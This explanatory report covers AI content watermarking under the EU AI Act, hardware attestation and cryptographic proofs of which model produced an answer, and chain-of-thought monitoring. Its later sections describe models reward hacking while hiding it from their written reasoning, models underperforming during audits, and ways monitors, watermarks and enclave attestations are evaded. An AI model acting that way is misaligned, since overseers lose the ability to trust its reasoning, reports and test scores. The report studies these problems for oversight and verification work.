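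Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission and a board of member states judged it adequate. According to the Commission, 266 organisations had signed at least one of its two parts by 18 November. The 103 that signed the part on marking include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

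Friedl explains that the code requires at least two layers of marking, mainly metadata and invisible watermarks. Signatories must also keep testing their methods against new attacks and prohibit users from deliberately removing marks. They must offer the public free detectors for content other than ordinary text. PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, notes that the code restricts text detectors to specialists because these detectors are less reliable. OpenAI says the code does not require watermarks in outputs shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 English words.

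### How Anthropic and OpenAI have complied

The AI Act seems to have changed what companies do. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, reported that OpenAI had not released a text watermark that had been ready for about a year. OpenAI announced text watermarking in the EU in October 2026, and cites the Act as the reason. Anthropic also cites the Act. The table compares the two companies' current arrangements, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* and OpenAI's help page.

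| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Which text carries a watermark | Output of supported Claude models, worldwide | ChatGPT's output in the EU, and that of business customers anywhere who turn it on |
| Who can check text | Approved organisations, including regulators, media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools | Approved research and academic institutions |
| Marks on files | C2PA metadata | C2PA metadata and SynthID on images, SynthID on audio, C2PA metadata on PDFs |
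| Who can check files | Anyone | Anyone |

Anthropic watermarks text worldwide because it has no durable way yet to limit the watermark to one region. On 14 August it explained how the watermark would work in future models, and it has since added the watermark to many older ones. In six of those older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

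OpenAI opened a public verification tool for images in May 2026, and the tool now also accepts audio and PDFs. It checks an uploaded file for OpenAI's metadata or watermark. If it finds either, it reports that an OpenAI tool probably processed the file. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* notes that these measures cover only OpenAI's products, so an image from another company's generator would also produce an inconclusive result.

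### Why a missing mark proves so little

Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 texts in Spanish. AI systems generated 100 of them, and 50 of those came from a system whose watermark the newspaper can detect. If the detector performs as OpenAI's did for Spanish, it finds the mark in about 35 of the 50 and wrongly reports it in about 9 of the 900 that people wrote. About 80% of the flagged texts are then AI-generated, compared with 10% of all the texts. Of the roughly 956 texts without a detected mark, about 65, or 7%, are still AI-generated, so a missing mark is only weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

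The newspaper's false alarms would still matter to the nine people accused. A stricter threshold would clear most of them, but the detector would miss more marked text.

These numbers also apply only when nobody is trying to avoid detection. Someone who wants to deceive can bypass the mark by choosing a generator that doesn't add one. According to Google, SynthID Text runs as a logits processor, a step that adjusts the model's scores for possible next tokens before it picks one. Anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can leave that step out. European law binds the companies that supply AI systems, but it cannot ensure that text from modified software carries a mark.

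Editing can also remove a mark. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light edits but not a complete rewrite, and notes that people might no longer call a completely rewritten text AI-generated. That is a reasonable point about essays, but a false story remains false after a rewrite. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, reported that a developer had already released a tool that he said could remove Claude's watermark.

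Dishonest sellers could easily get the certificate they needed for the browser's padlock. Avoiding a watermark can be even easier, because deceivers only have to use a tool that doesn't add one. If enough of them do this, an AI-generated picture with a watermark will be more likely to come from an honest user than one without.

A found mark is more informative, but both companies warn that it does not show how much of the content the model produced. If a novelist has Claude translate her book, the translation carries a watermark because Claude chose every word, although the story is hers. Stan objects that Claude's watermark can also flag text the model only proofread, which the Act exempts. Anthropic replies that only the words Claude changes carry the mark, and there may be too few of them for it to be detected. The arithmetic above supports Anthropic for short texts with few corrections,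 but heavier editing could leave a detectable mark on a person's own work.

Marks can also be forged. Researchers have shown that outsiders can study the output of some watermarked models and learn to imitate the pattern without the key. A forged mark could make a genuine document look AI-generated and help someone dismiss it. Cryptographers have designed text watermarks that contain a digital signature, which would stop outsiders from making new marks. However, someone could still put a valid mark on another person's work by asking the real system to reword it.

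### The critics' case

In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that the EU law addresses a threat that never really arrived. In his view, people have mostly identified deepfakes correctly, and the more common trick is for someone caught on a real video to call it fake. He adds that many people are hostile to any use of AI, and a watermark gives them a way to accuse others. Because the watermark marks only whether someone used AI, a student who had a model polish her grammar could face the same accusation as one who had it write the essay. He expects the harm to fall mostly on people who use the tools properly, such as non-native English speakers and some disabled people.

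Friedl, by contrast, considers malicious synthetic media a grave danger, but he thinks the law handles it badly because it applies one technical rule to problems as different as fraud and disinformation. Whoever is right about deepfakes, Masnick's objection about honest users depends on who has the detector and how they interpret the result. For now the public cannot check text for either company's watermark, which limits casual accusations. But Anthropic's list of eligible organisations includes educational ones, and a student has a lot to lose if a teacher treats a detected mark as proof of cheating.

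Wider access would also create what Friedl calls a detection dilemma. The more people can use a detector, the easier it is for a deceiver to check whether an altered file still carries its mark. He would prefer to restrict the detectors for images, audio and video at least partly as well, because determined deceivers have most to gain there. He also wants large providers to help develop forensic detectors, which look for traces of AI generation in files that have no mark. Forensic detectors are currently less reliable than watermarks, but they are sometimes the only method left. But if access is restricted, a reader who doubts a picture would have to rely on someone else to check it.

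European broadcasters warned in the EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026) that the draft guidelines defined "deepfake" so broadly that trusted media would have to put visible labels on too much of their content. If labels appear on large amounts of accurate journalism, viewers have less reason to treat a label as a warning.

Masnick later raised a privacy concern from WITNESS, which generally supports transparency rules. His Techdirt article *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) describes WITNESS's hypothetical case of a filmmaker whose editing software attaches her name to every file by default, including a clip she means to send anonymously. This risk comes from C2PA metadata, while Anthropic says its text watermark contains nothing about the user. But the marking law encourages companies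 to adopt both metadata and watermarks, and WITNESS worries that governments could later require creators to identify themselves in the metadata.

### Why partial coverage can still help

A check that a determined deceiver can avoid may still catch careless ones. Many people who pass on a fake picture did not make it and don't know whether it carries a mark. If a newsroom finds OpenAI's watermark in a supposed photograph of an explosion, it has good reason not to publish the picture as a photograph, whether or not other generators add watermarks. The watermark and the metadata also fail in different circumstances, so using both improves the newsroom's chance of finding at least one. Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026) accept in *Why Content Provenance Won't Solve the Trust Problem* that information about origin cannot tell people what to believe, but consider it necessary infrastructure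 for making digital content more transparent.

The case for marking AI-generated content is strongest for images, where anyone can use the detector and it is useful to know that an image was generated. It is weaker for text, because most readers cannot check for the mark, and text can be equally misleading whether a person or a model wrote it. In both cases, the benefit depends on people not treating unmarked files as authentic. If marks become so common that people trust files without them, a deceiver using a generator that doesn't add marks will fool people more easily than before.

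## Signed proof of which software produced an answer

An answer from a language model usually comes with no evidence of its origin, unlike a signed photograph, which comes with evidence of which camera took it. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out that customers of a hosted model receive only text, so they cannot tell which model wrote it. Providers may have a reason to mislead them, because a provider could save money by sending some requests to a smaller model, storing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) less precisely, dropping part of a long conversation, or reusing an old answer to a similar question. According to Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, customers cannot detect this from the text if the provider does it rarely enough.

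The trust question is whether someone can rely on an answer and on the company that supplied it. The checkable property is that a particular program, running a particular model, produced the answer. The linking assumption is that this program and model give answers good enough to rely on, which somebody has to establish separately.

### Enclaves and attestations

If a provider signs a statement that it used the right model, the evidence comes from the party whose honesty is in doubt, as Song notes. Hardware can supply more independent evidence. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that even the operating system cannot read an enclave's memory, and that debugging tools do not work inside it. The machine's operator can therefore run a program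 in an enclave but cannot watch or alter it.

When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash, called the measurement, of the program inside. On request, the hardware uses a protected private key to sign an attestation containing the measurement and any short piece of data the program supplies. A chain of certificates, like those used on the web, connects this key to the chipmaker or cloud company.

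A measurement is useful only to someone who knows which program it belongs to. If the code is public, anyone can build the program, compute its measurement and compare it with the one reported. For the same reason, Apple lets outsiders inspect the software on the servers that develop its signed photographs.

The trusted base includes the chip, its keys and the measured program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that large models need GPUs, which are separate from the main processor, so the protection has to extend to them. Some GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own enclave features.

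### From a question to a verified receipt

An attestation identifies a program, while a receipt also identifies the model, the question and the answer. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposed a format for receipts in a March 2026 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. The draft expired in September.

Suppose a pharmacist asks a hosted model whether two medicines interact. With receipts of this kind, the exchange would go as follows:

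1. The provider starts the enclave. The program inside generates a signing key, and the hardware signs an attestation that contains the program's measurement and the matching public key.
2. The pharmacist's software checks the attestation's signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
3. It sends the question with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
4. The program runs the model and writes a receipt containing the nonce, the time, and hashes of the model's weights, the question, the answer and the attestation. It signs the receipt with the key from step 1.
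5. The pharmacist's software checks this signature, recomputes the hashes of the question and answer, and compares the model's hash with a known one. It also checks the nonce, so the provider cannot reuse an old receipt.

The receipt itself costs almost nothing. Tsyrulnikov's example is 599 bytes long, and computing the hashes and the signature took about 37 microseconds.

A valid signature is not enough if the pharmacist's software skips the other steps. The draft recommends putting the public key in the attestation but does not require it. If it is missing, she can't tell whether the signing key came from an enclave. The receipt includes only a hash of the attestation, so her software has to obtain and check the attestation separately. Comparing the model's hash with a known one is also optional. For a closed model, the known hash would usually come from the provider, so a match would show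 that the provider used the same file as before, but not that the file is the model it advertises.

Even when the check is complete and every hash matches, the model can be wrong about the two medicines. Tsyrulnikov warns that a model with the correct hash may still produce harmful or incorrect answers.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to guardrails, which are programs that check an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and block those they classify as unsafe. A developer can advertise a guardrail without running it, and users of an online agent cannot check whether it is running. The developer may also have good reasons to keep the agent's prompts and design secret.

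In their design, a public program contains the guardrail and handles all of the agent's input and output. The enclave measures this program, and the developer then loads the private agent into it. For each response, the hardware signs the program's measurement together with a hash of the request and response. A user can then confirm, without seeing the agent, that the response passed through the guardrail.

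Jin and colleagues tested the design by running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an Amazon enclave with GPT-5.1 as its model. They also deployed it as a Telegram bot, and other users could ask for proof in the chat. The two guardrails were Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies harmful content, and Loki, which extracts factual claims from a response and checks them by searching the web.

| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Added time |
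|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Agent's response, same test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Agent's response, same test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing the attestation took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one, because the enclave has to keep all its software in memory, but it still cost only 19 cents an hour.

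The researchers then tampered with the system, changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the response in another 100. The user's check detected every change. This confirms that the hashes and signatures work as intended, but a dishonest developer doesn't need to make any of these changes.

Because the guardrail is public, the developer can search in advance for harmful responses it lets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users and still presents a valid proof. They warn against interpreting or advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

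The guardrails also make many mistakes without an adversary. In the tests, Llama Guard 3 passed 89% of the safe examples but also 46% of the unsafe ones. If one response in ten is unsafe, the share of unsafe responses among those that pass is (0.10 × 0.46) ÷ (0.10 × 0.46 + 0.90 × 0.89), or 5.4%. Even a perfect proof that this guardrail ran would therefore only about halve the user's risk of getting an unsafe response, and a developer who searched for the guardrail's failures would reduce the benefit further.

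Another weakness is that the enclave does not measure the developer's agent. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the guardrail even after the hardware has measured it. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add only prompts, which cannot execute. In their tests, GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard 3 ran on outside services, so the proof covers the code that called those services but not which model replied.

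The proof still helps honest developers, who can show that they run the guardrail they advertise. Jin and colleagues expect most users to rely on expert opinion about which public guardrails are good. That is still a trust judgment, but experts can make it once for a public guardrail instead of separately for every developer's secret one.

### Certificates for safety tests

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies the same tools to safety testing. An auditor may not want to show a developer the test questions, and the developer may not want to hand over the model's weights. Customers also cannot check that the model they use is the one the auditor tested.

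In an optional first step, an enclave compresses the model and signs a record that links the original to the compressed version. An enclave then receives the encrypted model from the developer and the encrypted test from the auditor, runs the test, and publishes an attestation with the score and hashes of the model and the test. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave loads it only if its hash matches the one in the audit. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the model, the prompt and the score.

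The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to four bits per weight, on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. Amazon's enclaves had no GPU, so the prototype produced only 1.8 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores, and $0.12 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with enclave features to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

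A valid certificate shows that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the test measures anything that matters for safety. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for a developer to train the model on them, but it also prevents customers from judging whether the questions are any good. Customers must therefore rely on the judgment of the auditor and the regulator, who agree on the test. A model that deliberately underperforms during the test would also get a valid certificate, with a misleading score.

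Another gap arises because the protocol lets a developer test the compressed model and deploy the original, on the grounds that the two are similar. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on the knowledge test MMLU, while the original answered 58.9%. On the toxicity test, the failure rates were 2.4% and 2.6%. The two versions may therefore score similarly on some tests but not others, and customers cannot tell from the certificate which tests those are.

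Customers also have to trust the hardware company. The auditor can reduce this dependence by repeating the test on enclaves from several companies, so people can choose which attestation to believe. But then a flaw in any one company's enclaves could leak the model's weights or the secret test.

### What happens after launch

The measurement covers the program as it was when the enclave started. Some programs have memory errors that let a specially made input overwrite part of their memory. The machine's operator delivers every input, so they can exploit such an error to take control of the program without changing its measurement.

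At the Network and Distributed System Security (NDSS) Symposium in February 2026, Huang, Kao and colleagues, in *EXIA*, proposed measuring the inputs as well. A separate component, which the main program cannot alter, hashes each input before the program receives it and updates a running value:

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

H is a hash function, eᵢ is the measurement of the i-th input, and m₀ is a fixed starting value. The final value depends on every input and on their order. A user who sent three questions can compute the same chain and compare the results. If the operator added a fourth input or changed one of the three, the two values will differ. A malicious input cannot erase its own record, because the component records it before the program processes it.

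The method added only 0.47% to the time needed to train a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the largest language model tested. For small image classifiers, it added between 0.5% and 18.3% to the time needed to produce answers, and the overhead fell as the program processed more images at once.

The user has to know every input, which is possible with a public training set or a private session, but not with an agent that reads web pages or a program that handles many customers' requests together. A matching value also shows only that the inputs were the expected ones, not that they were harmless. If a user pastes in a web page with a planted instruction, the values match, but the model may still follow the instruction. Huang and colleagues' guarantee excludes physical attacks on the hardware and failures caused by expected inputs, which they count as reliability problems.

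### Attacks on server enclaves

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the enclaves in current Intel and AMD server processors. Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had come out shortly before and target servers with an older type of memory. All three require physical access to the server. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system.

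TEE.fail broke the secrecy of the enclave's memory, and attestation failed as a result. The researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), extracted private keys, including in some cases the attestation keys of fully updated machines. Someone with such a key can sign an attestation for software that never ran in an enclave. The user's software accepts the false attestation because the signature is valid and the certificate is genuine. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also affected Nvidia's GPUs, because their attestation depends on the processor's enclave.

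Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason AMD plans no mitigation. In its reply to the two earlier attacks, Intel (2025) advised people who rely on attestations to understand how the machines they are trusting are physically protected. Nvidia acknowledged the findings, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a fix requires changes to the processor's encryption hardware, and notes that machines in well-guarded data centres are harder to attack this way.

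The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a customer who rents an enclave from a cloud company and mainly fears intruders. It is much less reassuring when the customer wants to check the company that owns the machine, because the owner has the access these attacks require. Schnabl and colleagues relied on memory encryption to stop physical attackers, which is more than Intel and AMD promise. Proof-of-guardrail and their prototype both ran on Amazon's enclave system, where a dishonest developer would not have physical access to the machine, but users of either one have to trust Amazon.

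AMD responded differently to an attack called Fabricked, disclosed in April 2026, which let a malicious cloud host forge attestations without physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reported that AMD released firmware fixes and advised customers to ask their cloud provider whether it had installed them. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes fixes the company released in December 2025 for a flaw that did require physical access, even though it considered the flaw out of scope.

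When governments want to check each other's AI systems, the owner of the machines is even more capable. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI systems in use. Fifteen of them have commercial technology in production, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

### Checking without an enclave

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which, like a hash, fixes them without revealing them. For each answer, the provider proves that the committed model produced that output from the given prompt. The customer relies on the cryptography and the checking software, and does not have to repeat the computation. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights.

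These proofs require exact arithmetic, but ordinary inference rounds numbers at every step, and the results can vary with the hardware and with how the provider groups requests. Solberg therefore converted the model Qwen2.5-32B to a version that uses only whole numbers. On a sample of Wikipedia text, the two versions ranked the same token as most likely 86.3% of the time. The proof applies only to the whole-number version, so the provider has to serve that version to customers. On the newer Qwen3 models, the conversion changed scores on two standard benchmarks by less than two percentage points.

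Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. They suit open models and auditors who can handle large files, since a proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights, and its proof is about 19 MB. According to Solberg, FlashProve checks only one token per proof by default, and even checking the whole reply would not reveal that the provider had cut it short.

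Checking a random sample of the computation takes far less time than proving all of it, though it can miss a fault outside the sample. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares the two approaches on Llama-2-7B. The older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove the whole computation. The sampling method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the computation and a tiny fraction of a millisecond to open each value the customer asks to see.

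Song's design chooses the number of random checks to meet a target guarantee. If half of the computation is wrong, one check misses the fault with probability 1/2, and 105 checks all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider who tries 2⁶⁴ times succeeds with probability at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹. But the default threshold is one half, so the guarantee does not cover a provider who replaces 49% of the tokens in every answer. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires about 6.6 times as many checks. The design works with ordinary inference, but so far the reported proofs of whole models cover only small models.

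Another option is to use a small enclave to check an untrusted GPU's work. Most of a model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices, and Freivalds' algorithm can check a product without repeating the multiplication. To check that A × B = C, the enclave picks a random column of zeros and ones, v, and compares A × (B × v) with C × v. For n × n matrices, this takes roughly 3n² multiplications instead of n³. If C is wrong, each random column exposes the error at least half the time, so twenty columns miss it less than once in a million. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, developed related checks for the inexact arithmetic of language models.

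Someone else could also check the answer by running the model again. They would need the weights, the full prompt and the random numbers the provider used to choose tokens, and Song points out that customers of a closed model never have these. Small rounding differences also complicate the comparison, because they can change one token and therefore everything after it.

Statistical tests can check many answers for signs that a provider has swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calculates how unlikely a provider's responses would be if they came from the advertised model, allowing for legitimate differences in how companies run it. All 26 ordinary honest services passed. The test needed a few hundred requests to detect providers that replaced the model for 10% of requests.

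| Method | Tested on | Reported cost | What the customer relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail in an enclave (Jin and colleagues) | An agent that calls outside models | 25–38% more time | The cloud company's hardware, and the outside services |
| Enclave that checks a GPU (Chen and colleagues) | Models with 3–14 billion parameters | First token arrives 3.1–5.2 times sooner than with the whole model in the enclave | The processor's maker |
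| Full proof, weights not hidden (Solberg) | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one GPU; 41–50 times as long as inference | Cryptography |
| Full proof, weights hidden (FlashProve, as reported by Song) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | 71–93 times as long as processing the prompt | Cryptography |
| Statistical test (Mei and colleagues) | Two model families on real services | Cents, and a few minutes on a GPU | The auditor, and equal treatment of auditors and customers |

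A provider that recognised the auditor's requests could send them to the advertised model and send everyone else's to a different one. A cheap statistical test may still be enough for a customer who wants to know whether a provider usually serves the advertised model. But a court that must establish which model wrote one answer would need a receipt or a proof for that answer.

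## Monitoring a model's written reasoning

A receipt can identify which model wrote an answer, but not how the model reached that answer. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers look through this text for warning signs. This replaces a trust judgment, whether the model intends harm, with a checkable property, whether a monitor flags signs of harm in the model's written reasoning. The monitor is typically another language model that reviews the first model's reasoning and actions, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

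The linking assumption is that a model has to plan serious harm in writing, and that the written plan matches what the model is doing. The trusted base includes the monitor, the log it reads and the model's training, which must not teach the model to write misleading reasoning. If the monitor overlooks a plan that is plainly in the text, that is a false pass. A gap is harder to deal with because the harm happens without any sign of it in the text.

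### What a chain of thought is

A language model computes each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers. One pass through the stack, called a forward pass, can perform only a limited number of sequential steps. To solve a problem that needs more steps, an ordinary model has to write down intermediate results and continue from them. Asked for 47 × 86, it might write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add the two to get 4,042. Researchers call this text a chain of thought.

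A reader can follow a calculation from its written partial results, and should be able to follow a harmful plan in the same way. An agent that set out to sabotage a project would have to decide what to change, when to change it and how to explain it afterwards. If this takes more steps than fit into a forward pass, some of them should appear in its written reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore recommended that developers invest in monitoring this reasoning alongside their other safety methods, but warned that the opportunity to do so may be fragile.

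Monitoring written reasoning is fragile because training favours text that leads to good answers, whether or not that text is a complete or accurate account of the model's computation. A model can also do part of its reasoning in its internal layers without writing it down.

### Five conditions and a measure for each

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) divide the linking assumption into five conditions and ask developers to publish a measure for each.

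| Condition | How it can fail | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes its reasoning down and needs to | It reasons inside its layers instead | Outside experts' access to the raw reasoning and to details of the model's architecture |
| People can read the reasoning | The text drifts into a private shorthand | Average legibility, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) |
| The reasoning is faithful | The text does not match the computation | A set of tests, each aimed at a different kind of mismatch |
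| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, is misled or colludes with the model | Share of harmful behaviours that evade the monitor |
| Reading the reasoning adds something to watching actions | The text is too poor to help, or the actions reveal just as much | Detection rates with actions only, reasoning only and both |

Each condition depends on the ones before it, so an early failure makes the later ones irrelevant. Access comes first because nobody outside the company can repeat the other measurements without the raw text. Developers have reason to withhold it because competitors could train their own models on it, and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore ask that only qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, get access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI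 systems, has already received raw reasoning from several developers under agreed terms.

Researchers measure readability by having a language model grade the text and calibrating its grades against human ones. Poor readability is already a problem. In a report on misbehaviour by some of its agents, OpenAI printed plain-language versions beside excerpts from their reasoning, presumably because readers could not follow the originals.

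Testers need several tests of faithfulness because written reasoning can mislead in several ways. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. To detect this, testers add a cue to the question, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the cue's influence. A model may also need the extra computation that writing makes possible, even though the words mean little. To check for this, testers can alter the reasoning and see whether the answers get worse. Finally, a model might store information in its exact wording, in which case a paraphrase that keeps the apparent meaning would lower its performance.

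Tests with cues require a correction, because the model might have given the suggested answer anyway. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced a scoring method that several later studies have adapted. Let p₁ be the share of runs that end in the suggested answer when the cue is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent. Then

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of those answers that the cue can account for. The score is the share of them in which the reasoning acknowledges the cue, divided by R, with a maximum of 1.

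Suppose a model gives a certain answer 20% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with it. R is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75, so in at least three-quarters of the cases where the model gives that answer with the hint, the answer depended on the hint. If the reasoning mentions the hint in only 15% of those cases, the score is 0.15 ÷ 0.75, or 0.2. The score is evidence about the model's reasoning in general, but it does not identify which answers depended on the hint.

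Davies and Bearman compared these five measures with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. All three companies fully disclosed one measure, the benefit of reading the reasoning, and partly disclosed the other four. The companies define the measures differently, so an outsider cannot use the figures to rank their models. Most of the figures come from the companies' private tests.

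### Google's accidental experiment

A developer who finds bad intentions in a model's reasoning may want to train them away, but an accident at Google showed how this can go wrong. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model grades each attempt at a task, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn high grades more common. Reward hacking means earning a high grade through a shortcut the developers did not intend, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

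Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Someone who judged the training by what the model wrote would have concluded that it was working.

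For example, suppose an attempt scores 1 point if it passes the tests and loses half a point if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt that fails scores 0, a hack that the model discusses openly scores 0.5, and a silent hack scores 1. Training will favour the silent hack over the open one, and both over an honest failure. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, but the model could avoid it by no longer writing about them.

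A hypothetical example shows the effect on a monitor. Suppose the model writes 1,000 solutions at the start and 1,000 at the end, with hacks increasing from 100 to 126, in line with the 26% rise, and the monitor flags every hack that the reasoning mentions and nothing else. It flags 89 hacks and misses 11 at the start, then flags 80 and misses 46 at the end. Alarms fall by a tenth, which looks like a slight improvement, but the share of hacks among unflagged solutions rises from 1.2% to 5.0%.

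Google could detect the problem because it also examined the solutions, which gave it a measure that did not depend on the reasoning. It also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. However, this was one small run, separate from any production model. Neither percentage is an exact count of hacks, because the 61% is based on counting words and the 26% on counting features of solutions.

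The accident fits earlier deliberate experiments. A 2025 paper, quoted in thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, found that direct pressure on the reasoning can quickly lead models to hide their intent while continuing to cheat. In Google's run, unplanned pressure eroded the reasoning. This needed no adversary, because training itself favours whatever raises the grade, as Goodhart's law would predict. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

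### A bad reward can be enough

Keeping the reasoning out of the reward is sensible, but it does not guarantee that the reasoning will be informative. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained models with rewards that depended only on the final output. In each of three tasks, the reward favoured behaviour that differed from the instructions. They trained a second copy of each model with the correct reward, so any difference between the two copies came from the reward.

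The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the instructions and the reasoning but not the output, and predicted whether the model was following the instructions. The table shows averages over three open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

| Task | Instruction | What the faulty reward favoured | Outputs that hacked | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Stay within a word limit | Going over the limit | 100% | 0.21 |
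| Judging | Rate two answers that people liked equally | Preferring the one from Gemini | 98% | 0.02 |
| Coding | Write a correct program | Passing some of the tests but not all | 62% | 0.16 |

The score combines the share of hacks that the monitor flags, corrected as in the hint example, with how well it avoids false alarms. A perfect monitor would score 1, and one that flagged half of all cases at random would score about 0.25. This monitor did worse mainly because it flagged only 18% of hacks on average. The coding scores varied widely between repeated runs, so the differences between tasks are less certain than the finding that scores were low overall.

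In the length task, the models wrote up to three times the permitted number of words, even though their reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit. Yan and Hewitt attribute this to models reasoning mainly about what is in the prompt, which contained the instruction but not the reward. Training changed the models' output but left much of their reasoning as it was, so the reasoning described a task the models were no longer doing.

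The rewards were cruder than most real mistakes, since a developer is unlikely to reward a program for failing tests. A word count would also have exposed the length hack at once. But developers often use rewards that are wrong in less obvious ways, and they rely on the reasoning to reveal hacks they did not think to look for. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* provides some evidence from a less artificial setting. It describes models that learned to hack while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. This happened when the training included a penalty for drifting from the original model, which may have helped preserve the honest-sounding text.

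Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They showed a language model examples of attempts that had earned high and low rewards and asked it to guess what the reward favoured. They kept the guess that most improved an untrained model's reward and added it to the prompts during training. The models began to discuss the faulty goal openly, with sentences such as "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the metric. Nobody needs to know the hack beforehand, but a language model must be able to recognise the pattern in the attempts, which would be harder for a subtle fault.

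### When the model needs its reasoning

One defence of monitoring is that these failures occur when the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that when a model can find the answer internally, the text may be only a justification after the fact, but text the model needs to reach the answer should be informative. If so, monitoring would still work for difficult tasks, which presumably include causing serious harm.

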